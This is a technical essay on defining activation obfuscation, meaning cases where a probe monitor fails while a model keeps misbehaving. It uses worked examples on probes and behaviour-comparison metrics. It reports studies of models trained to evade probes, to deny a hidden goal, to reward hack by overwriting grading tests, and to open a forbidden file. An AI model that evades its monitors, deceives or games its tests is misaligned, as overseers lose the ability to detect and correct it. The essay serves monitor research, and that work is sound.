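# The behavior-preservation clause in definitions of activation obfuscation

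## Activation monitors and what it means for one to fail

Activation obfuscation occurs when a monitor that reads a neural network's internal activations no longer detects a property such as harmfulness or dishonesty, even though the network continues the behavior that the monitor's builders wanted to catch. The requirement that behavior stay the same is the behavior-preservation clause. Without it, the term would also cover a model that had stopped misbehaving, since the monitor would detect nothing in that case either.

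Commercial systems now use activation monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this work informed the monitors Google has since put into its Gemini models. The main attraction is low cost. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of running the first, whereas an activation monitor adds only a little arithmetic on activations the model has already computed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues found in *Telling FIBS* (2026) that activation monitors can now also beat language models that read an AI agent's actions and look for sabotage.

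### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has 80 layers. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer and token position.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the token's starting vector plus everything that the earlier layers have added:

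h = starting vector + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

The vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. In a made-up example with three numbers, a token starts as (0.5, −1, 0). Layer 1 adds (1, 0.5, 1) and layer 2 adds (0.5, 0, 1), so the residual stream after layer 2 is (2, −0.5, 2). Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it, which makes it a natural place to attach a monitor.

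### Linear probes

The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio introduced it in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a tool for studying what the middle layers of a network do, and its use as a safety device came later. To build one, researchers collect texts that carry a label, say harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b that separate the two groups as well as possible. The score of a new activation h is

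w·h + b

which means: multiply each number in h by its weight, add up the products, and add b. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the text.

If fitting gave w = (1.5, 1, −0.5) and b = −1, the invented activation (2, −0.5, 2) from above would score 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the monitor would flag it. A second token with the activation (0.5, 0.5, 2) would score 0.75 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.75 and pass.

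A conversation has many tokens, so a probe's builders have to decide how to combine the tokens' scores, for instance by taking the mean, the maximum or the last one. They also have to pick a layer. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested candidate layers and chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Some newer probes are small neural networks that read several layers and many tokens at once. All of these probes still produce a score and compare it with a threshold, and the builders choose that threshold by deciding how to trade false alarms against misses. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimizing a weighted mix of the two, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic.

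### Measuring detection

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so researchers often report recall at a fixed false positive rate. For example, they might set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of harmless cases, then measure the share of harmful cases it flags.

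AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is what random scores would give, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

A monitor can look excellent by AUROC and still miss most of what matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 43 of 100 harmful messages outscore every harmless message, and that the other 57 outscore only 92% of them. The AUROC is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.92, or about 0.95. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the monitor catches just the 43. McKenzie and colleagues met something close to this in practice. Their best probe for conversations with high stakes, such as medical or financial advice, had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on the development datasets, yet it caught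 only 43% of the high-stakes cases in the test data at a 1% false positive rate. (The best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%.)

Comparisons between monitors also depend on the measure. In tests on sabotage by AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a best AUROC of 98.7% for probes and 97.7% for text monitors. But at a 1% false positive rate, with one of the agents, a probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than the text monitor did. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on very few positive examples and found that adding synthetic examples raised AUROC by 0.026 on average and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104. A claim that a monitor failed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure fell and from what level. If a probe misses 57% of cases when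 its builders finish it, those misses reflect a mediocre probe rather than obfuscation.

### Original and refitted monitors

A probe is fitted to one model's activations, and its weights are not guaranteed to pick out the same concept in another model, or in the same model after more training. A probe can therefore miss many cases without anyone trying to hide them. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes fitted to the model they monitored caught 82.0% of the positive cases in one safety dataset at a 10% false positive rate, while probes transferred from other models without further calibration caught 55.4%.

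After a model changes, researchers can test two kinds of monitor. The original monitor is the detector from before the change, with the same layer, weights and threshold. A refitted monitor is a new detector trained on the changed model. If the original fails but a refitted one works, the activations still encode the concept, but the original no longer detects it reliably. If refitted monitors also fail, the activations may no longer encode the concept at all.

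The invented probe from earlier shows that a small change in activations can defeat an original monitor. If further training subtracts 1 from the first number of every activation, the harmful token's score drops from 0.5 to −1.0 and the harmless token's from −0.75 to −2.25. Both scores are now below the threshold of 0, so the monitor flags neither token. The gap between the scores is unchanged, though, and a new threshold of −1.6 would separate them again. AUROC would stay the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, which is one reason to count the threshold as part of the original monitor.

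In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), Libon and colleagues trained two language models to lower their scores on a fixed harmfulness probe. Scores fell for both harmful and harmless answers, until the average harmful answer was on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The models still gave harmful answers, and their scores stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. A new linear probe separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.88 in one model and 0.90 in the other, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

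Training can also do more than shift a probe's scores. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and found that the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 training updates. A uniform shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so the order of the scores must have changed. New linear probes still reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on one of the models, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, which means that it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. The activations still contained the information needed to tell them apart, since reversing the probe's sign would give 0.70 and refitted linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87.

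Refitted monitors sometimes fail too in these experiments, but less often. Fel and colleagues also trained image classifiers to identify birds without relying on whether the background was land or water. Under some of their training penalties, neither the original detector nor a newly fitted nonlinear one could find the background in the last layer, and they conclude that the network had stopped encoding it there. At a middle layer, a different method pushed a refitted linear probe down to an AUROC of 0.59 while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, so someone who tried only linear probes would have concluded that the background was gone. The claim that no refitted monitor works therefore covers only the monitors that were tried. Fel and colleagues rank the options for refitting in five levels, according to how much of the original monitor may change.

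In both studies, researchers fitted and tested new harmfulness probes by running a public dataset of labeled answers through the changed model. A high AUROC on such data shows that the model's activations still differ between harmful and harmless text, but not whether the model itself writes harmful text.

### What a silent monitor can mean

Suppose a monitor flagged 40 of every 1,000 conversations before a model update and flags none afterward. Sometimes this is because the behavior has stopped. Besides their harmfulness experiments, Libon and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, against probes for dishonesty, which they kept updating as the model changed. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The model's answers stayed coherent, and it objected to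 false premises it had previously gone along with.

The model may also be broken. When the same researchers trained models against continuously updated harmfulness probes, harmful answers became much rarer, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the responses to harmful requests at the checkpoints they selected. Many of the other responses changed the subject or only pretended to comply, and a large share, especially from Mistral 7B, was disrupted text, which a harmfulness monitor is not meant to flag. The models still kept at least 95% of their original performance on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so an operator who checked only those tests would have noticed very little.

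The behavior may also continue without the monitor detecting it, as in the runs where the harmfulness probe stayed fixed. An operator cannot tell this state from the other two using the monitor's output alone.

The same words can be misconduct in one setting and innocent in another, which makes it harder to decide whether the behavior continues. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny having this goal when asked. They also trained it to act like the original model with free-tier users. It denied the goal to both groups. Their probe for false statements flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, each time at a 2% false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the free-tier setting. If so, its denial there is not a lie, and the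 probe has not failed by leaving it unflagged. Tyagi and Heimersheim try to keep such cases out of their data by using only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it toward a false answer.

The behavior-preservation clause identifies cases where the behavior continues but the monitor does not detect it. It requires evidence from outside the monitor, obtained by comparing what the model wrote or did with what it wrote or did before. Fel and colleagues likewise report behavior and detection side by side, because the failure of a particular detector does not establish that the unwanted behavior has gone. They also prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation", which they think suggests an intent to conceal when the training procedure has only reduced its error.

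## Three meanings of "unchanged behavior"

Published definitions of activation obfuscation agree that a monitor fails while something else stays the same, but they differ on what that is. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three ways. In the introduction, obfuscated activations produce "undesired behavior" while fooling the monitor. The formal definition doesn't mention behavior and applies when the monitor's score is low even though the concept is "clearly present" in the input or the text the model generates. The abstract summarizes the results more broadly, as changes to activations that often preserve "a network's behavior".

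The same case can count as obfuscation under one of these wordings but not another. Suppose someone asks a model how to make a bomb and the model refuses. The request is clearly harmful, so if a monitor that reads it gives it a low score, the activations count as obfuscated under the formal definition. They don't under the wording in the introduction, because the model did nothing undesired. This matters in practice because Bailey and colleagues test some monitors that read only the end of the prompt and others that read the model's answer.

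Fel and colleagues use "circumvention" for unwanted behavior that persists "in a form the monitor no longer reports". They object to "obfuscation" partly because it hints at intent, but also because they use it for the outcome at the monitor, and "circumvention" for what training does to the model's representation of the concept. The two do not always occur together. In one of their experiments, a training penalty kept a language model from becoming more sycophantic, measured by how often it changed its answer when a user objected. They still report some circumvention in that run, because the direction that encodes sycophancy had partly moved and the original detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.981 to 0.931. "Obfuscation" is therefore the better word for a definition with a behavior-preservation clause, as long as nobody takes it to imply intent.

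### The three readings

The published wordings reduce to three conditions, which we call concept presence, target behavior and full function. Let M be the comparison model, M′ the model after some change, and x a request.

Concept presence holds if the concept appears in x or in the response of M′ to x. It applies to one case at a time and does not compare M′ with M.

The target-behavior condition holds if M′ still shows the behavior that the monitor's builders wanted to catch. Let B(x, y) be 1 if the response y to the request x counts as that behavior, and 0 otherwise. For a single request, the response of M′ must have B = 1. For a set of test requests, the share of responses with B = 1 must not be lower under M′ than under M by more than a tolerance that the researchers fix in advance.

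The full-function condition is much stricter. Language models usually pick each token at random from a distribution, so the same request can produce different responses. Let P(y | x) be the probability that M gives the response y to x, and P′(y | x) the same probability for M′. The condition is

P′(y | x) = P(y | x) for every request x and every response y.

It covers poems and arithmetic as well as bombs.

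A model that answers harmful requests can meet one of these conditions while failing the others. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* gives an example from a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse had been removed. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, this model began to write one. After training against continuously updated probes, it took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The target behavior is gone and the full function has changed, but the request is still harmful. A monitor should therefore flag this exchange if it checks requests, but not if it checks answers.

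The table below lists five ways a changed model might differ from a comparison model that answers a harmful request with working instructions.

| Change | Concept present? | Target behavior achieved? | Full function unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | In the request only | No | No |
| It tries to help, but its instructions are useless | Yes | No | No |
| It gives working instructions in different words | Yes | Yes | No |
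| It answers harmful requests as before but can no longer do arithmetic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only its activations change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row depends on how strictly B is defined. Useless instructions might count if the behavior is "complies with harmful requests", but not if it is "gives usable help". Bailey and colleagues had to make a similar choice for monitors that detect SQL, a language for querying databases. A query with a mistake is still SQL, so the concept is present and the monitor should flag it, but they count the behavior as achieved only if the query returns the correct entries.

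### Which reading implies which

If the full function is unchanged, M′ gives the same responses as M with the same probabilities, so any rate computed from those responses is also the same. The target behavior therefore persists if M showed it in the first place. If the target behavior persists and always involves the concept, the concept is present too. This condition holds in the running example because working instructions for a bomb are harmful text. The reverse implications do not hold, as the table shows. When the model refuses, the concept is still present in the request, but the target behavior is gone. Rewording a response changes the full function even though the target behavior persists.

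The chain breaks when the concept concerns the reason for an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) adopts a definition of monitorability as the ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, and leaves the choice of property to the experimenter. The property can concern the output itself or why the model produced it. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, is an example of the second kind. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and a model that does not know the material could give the same ones. Two models could then have identical full functions even though the concept, deliberate underperformance, is present in only one.

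The target-behavior reading is the most useful for most safety purposes. Under the concept-presence reading, a model that refuses every harmful request could still count as obfuscated if a monitor missed the requests. The full-function reading would exclude almost every real case, because further training nearly always changes some outputs. For example, a model that kept answering harmful requests undetected would not qualify if it had also become worse at arithmetic. The full-function reading is still valuable in theoretical work, where exact equality makes proofs possible.

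### Unchanged compared with what?

The target-behavior and full-function readings both need a comparison model, and published definitions seldom name one. The choice can decide the verdict.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One task was to solve programming problems, and the model could cheat, or "reward hack", by overwriting the tests that graded its code. A monitor penalized suspected hacks. The researchers compared the resulting models with three baselines: the model before training, a model trained on the same problems without the loophole, and a model trained with the loophole but no monitor.

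When the monitor was an ordinary probe or a language model acting as a judge, most runs still ended in reward hacking. This behavior matched the run that had no monitor but not the model before training, because the hacking emerged during training. If behavior had to match the earlier model, the behavior-preservation clause would not be met and these runs would not count as obfuscation, even though the model cheated and the monitor failed to stop it. For behavior that training creates, the sensible comparison is the same training without the monitor.

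The choice of comparison also affects judgments about general capability. Wong and colleagues tested the trained models with the loophole closed, so that only real solutions counted. Models trained with the language-model judge did slightly better than the model before training, so the monitored training did not reduce capability relative to that starting point. But they did far worse than the model trained without the loophole, and by that comparison the monitored training prevented most of what they could have learned.

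The candidate comparison models may all show the behavior, but at very different rates. Fel and colleagues trained a model on a number puzzle in which it had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and a forbidden file gave the exact number. Before training, the model opened the file in about 15% of attempts. After ten updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, it did so every time. In a hypothetical run with a monitor, the model might end at 15% while the monitor no longer catches anything. The behavior would then be as frequent as it was before training, which makes the run a case of obfuscation. But the rate would also be 85 percentage points lower than after ordinary training, and many researchers would call that a partial success. Both descriptions are accurate, so a report should include both.

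The running example has the same problem. When Libon and colleagues put harmful questions directly to the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, it scored 0.09 on StrongREJECT, and removing its refusals raised the score to 0.76. They then trained the version without refusals against a fixed probe, and it still gave harmful answers. Compared with the version they started from, the trained model kept its harmful behavior, perhaps in weakened form. A comparison with the standard model would instead show a change from refusal to compliance, but that change came from removing the refusals, not from training against the probe.

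#### The same model on other inputs

In the formal definition by Bailey and colleagues, the attacker doesn't retrain the model but alters the input to try to produce activations that the monitor misses. M and M′ are then the same network, so requiring the full function to stay unchanged excludes nothing. The comparison has to be between responses to different inputs. Using the unaltered request as the baseline can mislead, because the model may refuse it and answer the altered one, which is a change in behavior. A better baseline is another altered request that also gets a harmful answer but that the monitor catches. It corresponds to training without a monitor, since in both cases the behavior occurs and nothing pushes the activations to evade detection.

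A researcher can see some behaviors only by comparing a model's outputs on two inputs. Fel and colleagues distinguish the concepts that a model expresses from those that it relies on. For example, a program that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender internally without using it. A researcher can't tell from a single score whether the program uses gender, but can test this by changing only the gender on the résumé and checking whether the score changes. The target behavior here is the difference between the two outputs, and "unchanged" means that this difference is still there.

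When researchers compare a model across inputs, they also need to keep the monitor fixed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B received 15 different system-prompt instructions, with the same weights throughout. The model deceived a rival at almost the same rate under two of them (0.8029 and 0.8049), but truth probes refitted for each instruction had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080, as if the second prompt had reversed the model's representation of truth. A probe fitted under one reference instruction and then frozen scored 0.986 on the same trials where the refitted probe scored 0.080. The apparent reversal therefore came mostly from the refitting, which shows that a difference between two refitted monitors can come from the probes rather than the model.

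#### A baseline for the monitor

The monitor should be tested against a baseline too, because ordinary updates might break a probe without any pressure to evade it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a base model still work on models derived from it by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, even though the activations rotate. If a probe still works after a change of that size but fails after training against a monitor, pressure from the monitor is more likely to be the cause.

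The control has to change the model enough to be informative. The same study set aside some models trained by reinforcement learning because their activations were nearly identical to those of their base models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). Almost any probe would still work after such a small change, so testing a probe on these models would reveal little about whether probes withstand larger changes.

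### Four combinations of monitor and behavior

Once researchers have chosen a reading of "unchanged behavior" and a comparison model, they can ask separately whether the behavior persists and whether the monitor still works. The two answers can combine in four ways.

| | Target behavior persists | Target behavior gone |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor works | Detected behavior | Removal with the monitor intact |
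| Monitor fails | Activation obfuscation | Removal with the monitor lost |

If the model no longer produces the behavior, even a working monitor flags nothing in ordinary use, so a lack of flags doesn't show that the monitor is broken. To test the monitor, researchers run stored examples of the behavior through the changed model and check whether the monitor flags them.

The harmfulness experiments by Fel and colleagues show two of the combinations. Before training, Mistral 7B scored 0.70 on StrongREJECT and the original probe had an AUROC of 0.87, so the behavior was present and the probe could usually detect it. The researchers then trained the model with a reward based on a harmfulness direction in a frozen copy of the original model. Its StrongREJECT score fell to 0.01, while the original probe's AUROC fell only to 0.84, so training removed the behavior and left the monitor intact.

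In their number puzzle, one method penalized the model through a probe on its own activations and let training change those activations directly to lower the score. The model almost stopped opening the forbidden file and learned to solve the puzzles honestly. But when the researchers ran old examples of cheating and honest play through the trained model, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of example) had dropped from 0.98 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A refitted probe reached at least 0.97. The original probe wasn't missing any cheating at that point because there was almost none to detect, but it would have been of little use if the cheating had come back.

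Wong and colleagues found a similar loss in some of their coding runs. They built a probe from examples of the hack they wanted to prevent, taken from three earlier runs, and the probe suppressed the hacking. In new runs that presented the problems in a different order, the trained model's activations scored 0.32 lower than the base model's on the probe's scale of 0 to 1. There was no such drop when the researchers repeated the three earlier runs. They treat the drop as learned evasion, even though hacking had not taken over. Under the behavior-preservation clause, these runs do not count as obfuscation.

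The fourth combination, obfuscation itself, describes the runs in which Libon and colleagues trained against a fixed harmfulness probe. The label does not specify how the monitor fails. When Wong and colleagues used a probe as a penalty, the model first turned to hacks that the probe would have missed even on the base model's activations. Its activations shifted only later, which lowered the probe's score for the same text. Both stages fit the definition of activation obfuscation, because the monitor fails while the behavior continues. Only the later stage fits what Fel and colleagues mean by circumvention, because the model's representation has not yet changed in the earlier one.

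Real results do not always fit into one cell. Fel and colleagues also applied a continuously refitted probe to the Llama model without refusals. The model's StrongREJECT score dropped from 0.71 to 0.19, and the original probe's AUROC dropped from 0.87 to 0.52, so the monitor had clearly failed. Whether the behavior "persists" at 0.19 depends on the tolerance, and a researcher who chose the tolerance after seeing the result could put the run in either of the bottom cells.

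A broken model that produces nonsense is another difficult case, because it no longer shows the target behavior but has not improved. Wong and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the model solves problems less than half as often as it did before training, on the grounds that it has gamed the monitor. That rule makes sense for judging whether an intervention succeeded, but it is too broad for identifying obfuscation, since a model that can no longer write working code is not concealing any misconduct. Fel and colleagues instead exclude damaged models before making comparisons. To be included, a model must keep at least 95% of its original scores on general tests and answer at least 80% of a set of safe prompts.

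### The cryptographic precedent

Cryptographers faced a similar problem of definition when they studied program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it still does its job but nobody can understand how. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, include a functionality requirement in their definition. If C is the original program and O(C) the obfuscated one, then

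O(C)(x) = C(x) for every input x.

Program obfuscation would be trivial if the new program didn't have to behave like the original, since an empty program reveals nothing about the one it replaced. The behavior-preservation clause excludes broken models for the same reason.

The requirement puts almost no limits on the inside of the program, though a separate condition says it must not become much larger or slower. Barak and colleagues illustrate this freedom with a weaker kind of obfuscation, which must make any two programs of equal size that compute the same function indistinguishable. One method, far too slow to use, is to go through all programs of that size in a fixed order and pick the first that computes the function. Both originals then become the same program, however differently they were written.

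#### Approximate functionality

An obfuscated program might be acceptable even if it occasionally makes a mistake, but Barak and colleagues point out that a careless definition of "occasionally" would allow useless programs. Their example is a program that outputs 1 for a valid digital signature and 0 for anything else. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly find an input that makes it output 1, so a program that always outputs 0 would match it on every input they could find. But that program would be useless for checking signatures because it would reject every valid one.

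To exclude such cases, they require high reliability on each input separately. If f is the original function and D is the obfuscated program, which depends on random choices made by the obfuscator, then

Pr[D(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε for every input x,

where ε is a small number. The probability is over the obfuscator's random choices, with the input held fixed. The program that always outputs 0 fails this test, because on a valid signature it is wrong with probability 1.

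The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A model that answers harmful requests and a model that refuses them could still agree on the other 99.99%. Measured by average agreement, the second model's behavior is almost unchanged from the first's, even though the target behavior is gone. The full-function reading, once it is made approximate, therefore guarantees that the target behavior persists only if the approximation has to hold on the harmful requests themselves.

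A guarantee for every input is stronger than one about averages. If D errs with probability at most ε on each input, the expected share of errors under any fixed distribution of inputs is also at most ε. The probability that this share exceeds √ε is at most √ε, because a larger probability would push the expected share above ε. With ε = 0.01, the obfuscated program agrees with the original on at least 90% of inputs with probability at least 90%. A guarantee about averages does not imply one for every input, since a program that is right on 90% of inputs may always fail on the same 10%. Barak and colleagues proved that, if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, even approximate obfuscation is impossible in general when the guarantee must hold for every input. They left open whether obfuscation is possible if the program only has to be right on average.

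For programs that make random choices, they suggest requiring the distribution of outputs for each input to be the same or nearly the same. This is the closest match to the full-function reading for language models, and it needs a numerical measure of how much two distributions differ.

#### Where the analogy breaks

Program obfuscation and activation obfuscation hide different things. In the main definition that Barak and colleagues study, anything an efficient algorithm can compute from the obfuscated program must also be efficiently computable by running the original on chosen inputs. Anyone who runs the program can see its input-output behavior, and only its inner workings are secret. When a model answers a harmful request and an activation monitor misses it, a person or another monitor can still read the harmful answer in the output.

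Activation obfuscation also has a much lower standard of concealment. A cryptographic obfuscator has to defeat every efficient method of analysis, whereas activation obfuscation only has to defeat a particular monitor, and a refitted monitor may succeed within minutes. The impossibility result of Barak and colleagues therefore does not carry over. They construct programs whose source code anyone can recover from any other program that computes the same function, so no rewriting can hide it. This rules out a general method for hiding programs from all efficient analysis, but it has no bearing on whether one fixed probe can miss one concept.

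Cryptographers can also prove that a construction preserves a program's function on every input, while researchers who study large language models can usually test only a sample. Cryptographers need the whole function preserved because an obfuscated program has to replace the original in any application. An operator worried about a failed monitor mainly needs to know whether the model's harmful behavior remains, and would learn little about that from testing its arithmetic.

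## Measuring whether behavior has changed

To check whether a model still behaves as before, researchers run it and the comparison model on the same prompts and reduce the results to a number. Every common method misses some kind of change. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues arrange these measures by how much of the output they use. The coarsest compare overall scores, finer ones compare the models' answers item by item, and still finer ones compare the probabilities the models give each possible answer. The survey also covers methods that use gradients or join the layers of two models, but those depend on the models' internals, and testing the behavior-preservation clause requires evidence from outputs.

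The survey covers classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of labels. Language models write free text, so most of these measures apply only after someone labels each response as, for example, "correct" or "harmful".

### Benchmark scores

If q(M) is the share of benchmark questions that M answers correctly, the performance difference between two models is

|q(M) − q(M′)|.

The change in overall benchmark score is easy to compute and works well as a first check on general capability. It doesn't measure the target behavior unless the benchmark includes it, and it can be zero even when behavior has changed a great deal, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

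In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public records of individual answers. The two models had exactly equal accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different sets of questions right. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others.

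A score also depends on the rule researchers use to extract the final answer from a model's text. Singh took one unmodified model's responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and changed only this rule. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A model that only changes how it formats its answers could therefore seem to have gained or lost ability.

### Scores from a judge

For harmful answers, researchers usually ask another language model to act as a judge. It reads the request and the response and grades the response. StrongREJECT, which the harmfulness experiments described earlier used, is a judge of this kind. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built it because many earlier evaluations counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it was gibberish. Their score for one response is

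(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge grades how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those grades rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A non-refusal graded 4 for being specific and 3 for being convincing scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores 0, as does a compliant answer with no usable content.

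The score combines willingness with competence, and its average doesn't show how much each contributes. Suppose one model gives perfect harmful answers to 60% of requests and refuses the rest, while another answers every request at a quality of 0.6. Both average 0.6. A researcher who wants to know whether the target behavior persists should report the refusal rate alongside the score.

To validate the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people grade 1,361 responses. StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.012 higher than the human ones, whereas a simple search for refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.484. But the responses came from four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and a judge may do worse on a model that writes differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that do well in ordinary validation can perform near chance when an attack has distorted the outputs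 or the outputs come from an unfamiliar model. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that small changes in formatting and paraphrasing can also make judges less reliable.

Training against a monitor can change a model's style, which complicates checking the behavior-preservation clause with a judge. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on the other, it can create an apparent difference in behavior or hide a real one. For example, if both models give harmful answers to 80% of requests, but the judge recognizes 95% of the original model's harmful answers and only 75% of the trained model's, the measured rates would be 76% and 60%, and harmful behavior would seem to have declined. Having people grade a sample of responses from both models would expose the problem.

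The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the scores. In the version that *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces, the judge should "err on the side of giving higher scores" for how convincing a response is. That is a sensible precaution when looking for dangerous answers, but it makes a test of whether harmful behavior has survived more likely to find that it has.

### Execution tests

Some behaviors have results that a computer can check. If the target behavior is writing SQL that retrieves the right data, researchers can run each query on a database and compare the rows it returns with the correct ones. B(x, y) is 1 if they match and 0 if not, and the pass rate is the average of B over the test requests. This measure needs no judge and, unlike comparing text, ignores changes in style, since two queries with different wording can both pass.

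A test's weakness is that it covers only the cases someone put in it. For example, a query for people older than 30 and a query for people aged 30 or over return the same rows if nobody in the database is 30. Running the queries on several databases makes such coincidences less likely. The model must also be unable to change the tests, since the model that Wong, Engels and Nanda trained learned to overwrite the tests that graded its code.

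Execution tests work well when the behavior is completing a task. They are much less informative about sabotage, because a program with a hidden flaw can pass every ordinary test. A researcher studying a sabotage monitor would need a test that triggers the flaw.

### Disagreement and flips

Comparing answers item by item prevents gains and losses from canceling. If aᵢ and aᵢ′ are the two models' answers to question i, their disagreement over N questions is

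(number of questions where aᵢ ≠ aᵢ′) / N.

A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A change from one wrong answer to another is not a flip, so the flip rate is never higher than the disagreement rate.

In this invented example, two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Changed model right | Changed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison model right | 600 | 100 |
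| Comparison model wrong | 100 | 200 |

Each model gets 700 of the 1,000 questions right, so the performance difference is 0. But 200 answers, or 20%, flipped between right and wrong. If the models also gave different wrong answers to 50 of the 200 questions that both got wrong, their disagreement is 25%.

How large a disagreement can get depends on the models' error rates e and e′. Klabunde and colleagues give the range as

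|e − e′| ≤ disagreement ≤ min(e + e′, 1).

In the example, both error rates are 30%, so disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Two models that each get 2% of questions wrong can't disagree on more than 4%, and a disagreement of 4% would mean they share no errors. Low disagreement on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of similar behavior.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a test of compressed language models, although machine-learning researchers had long studied disagreement under names such as "churn". The paper looked mainly at quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. It compared 16-bit chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with versions made by six quantization methods. Accuracy usually changed by less than 1 percentage point. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a 4-bit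 version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had the same accuracy as the original to two decimal places, yet 6.09% of its answers had flipped. The highest flip rate in the main comparison was 13.6%, but accuracy also fell by 2.36 points in that case, so the change was not hidden.

Compression corrects about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between a model's two most likely answers, which is usually smaller when the model is wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the margin averaged 0.715 for correct answers and 0.493 for incorrect ones. A small disturbance therefore changes a larger share of the wrong answers, and some of those become correct.

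The same researchers tested whether flips on multiple-choice questions indicate changes in longer responses. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lost only 0.78 points of accuracy on MMLU, but 5.65% of its answers flipped. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded its responses in 80 two-part conversations, its average score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10. The researchers also read the responses themselves and found that the 4-bit version made more mistakes and ignored more instructions than the original. They present flips as a warning that behavior has changed, though the change may not matter for a particular use.

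For activation obfuscation, the useful measure of behavior change counts the prompts on which a model switches between showing and not showing the target behavior B. Suppose that two models each comply with 70 of 100 harmful requests, and that the monitor doesn't flag 30 of the second model's responses. If those 30 are the refusals, the monitor has made no errors, but if they are all harmful answers, it has missed 43% of the harmful answers. Overall rates can't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to record behavior and detection for each response.

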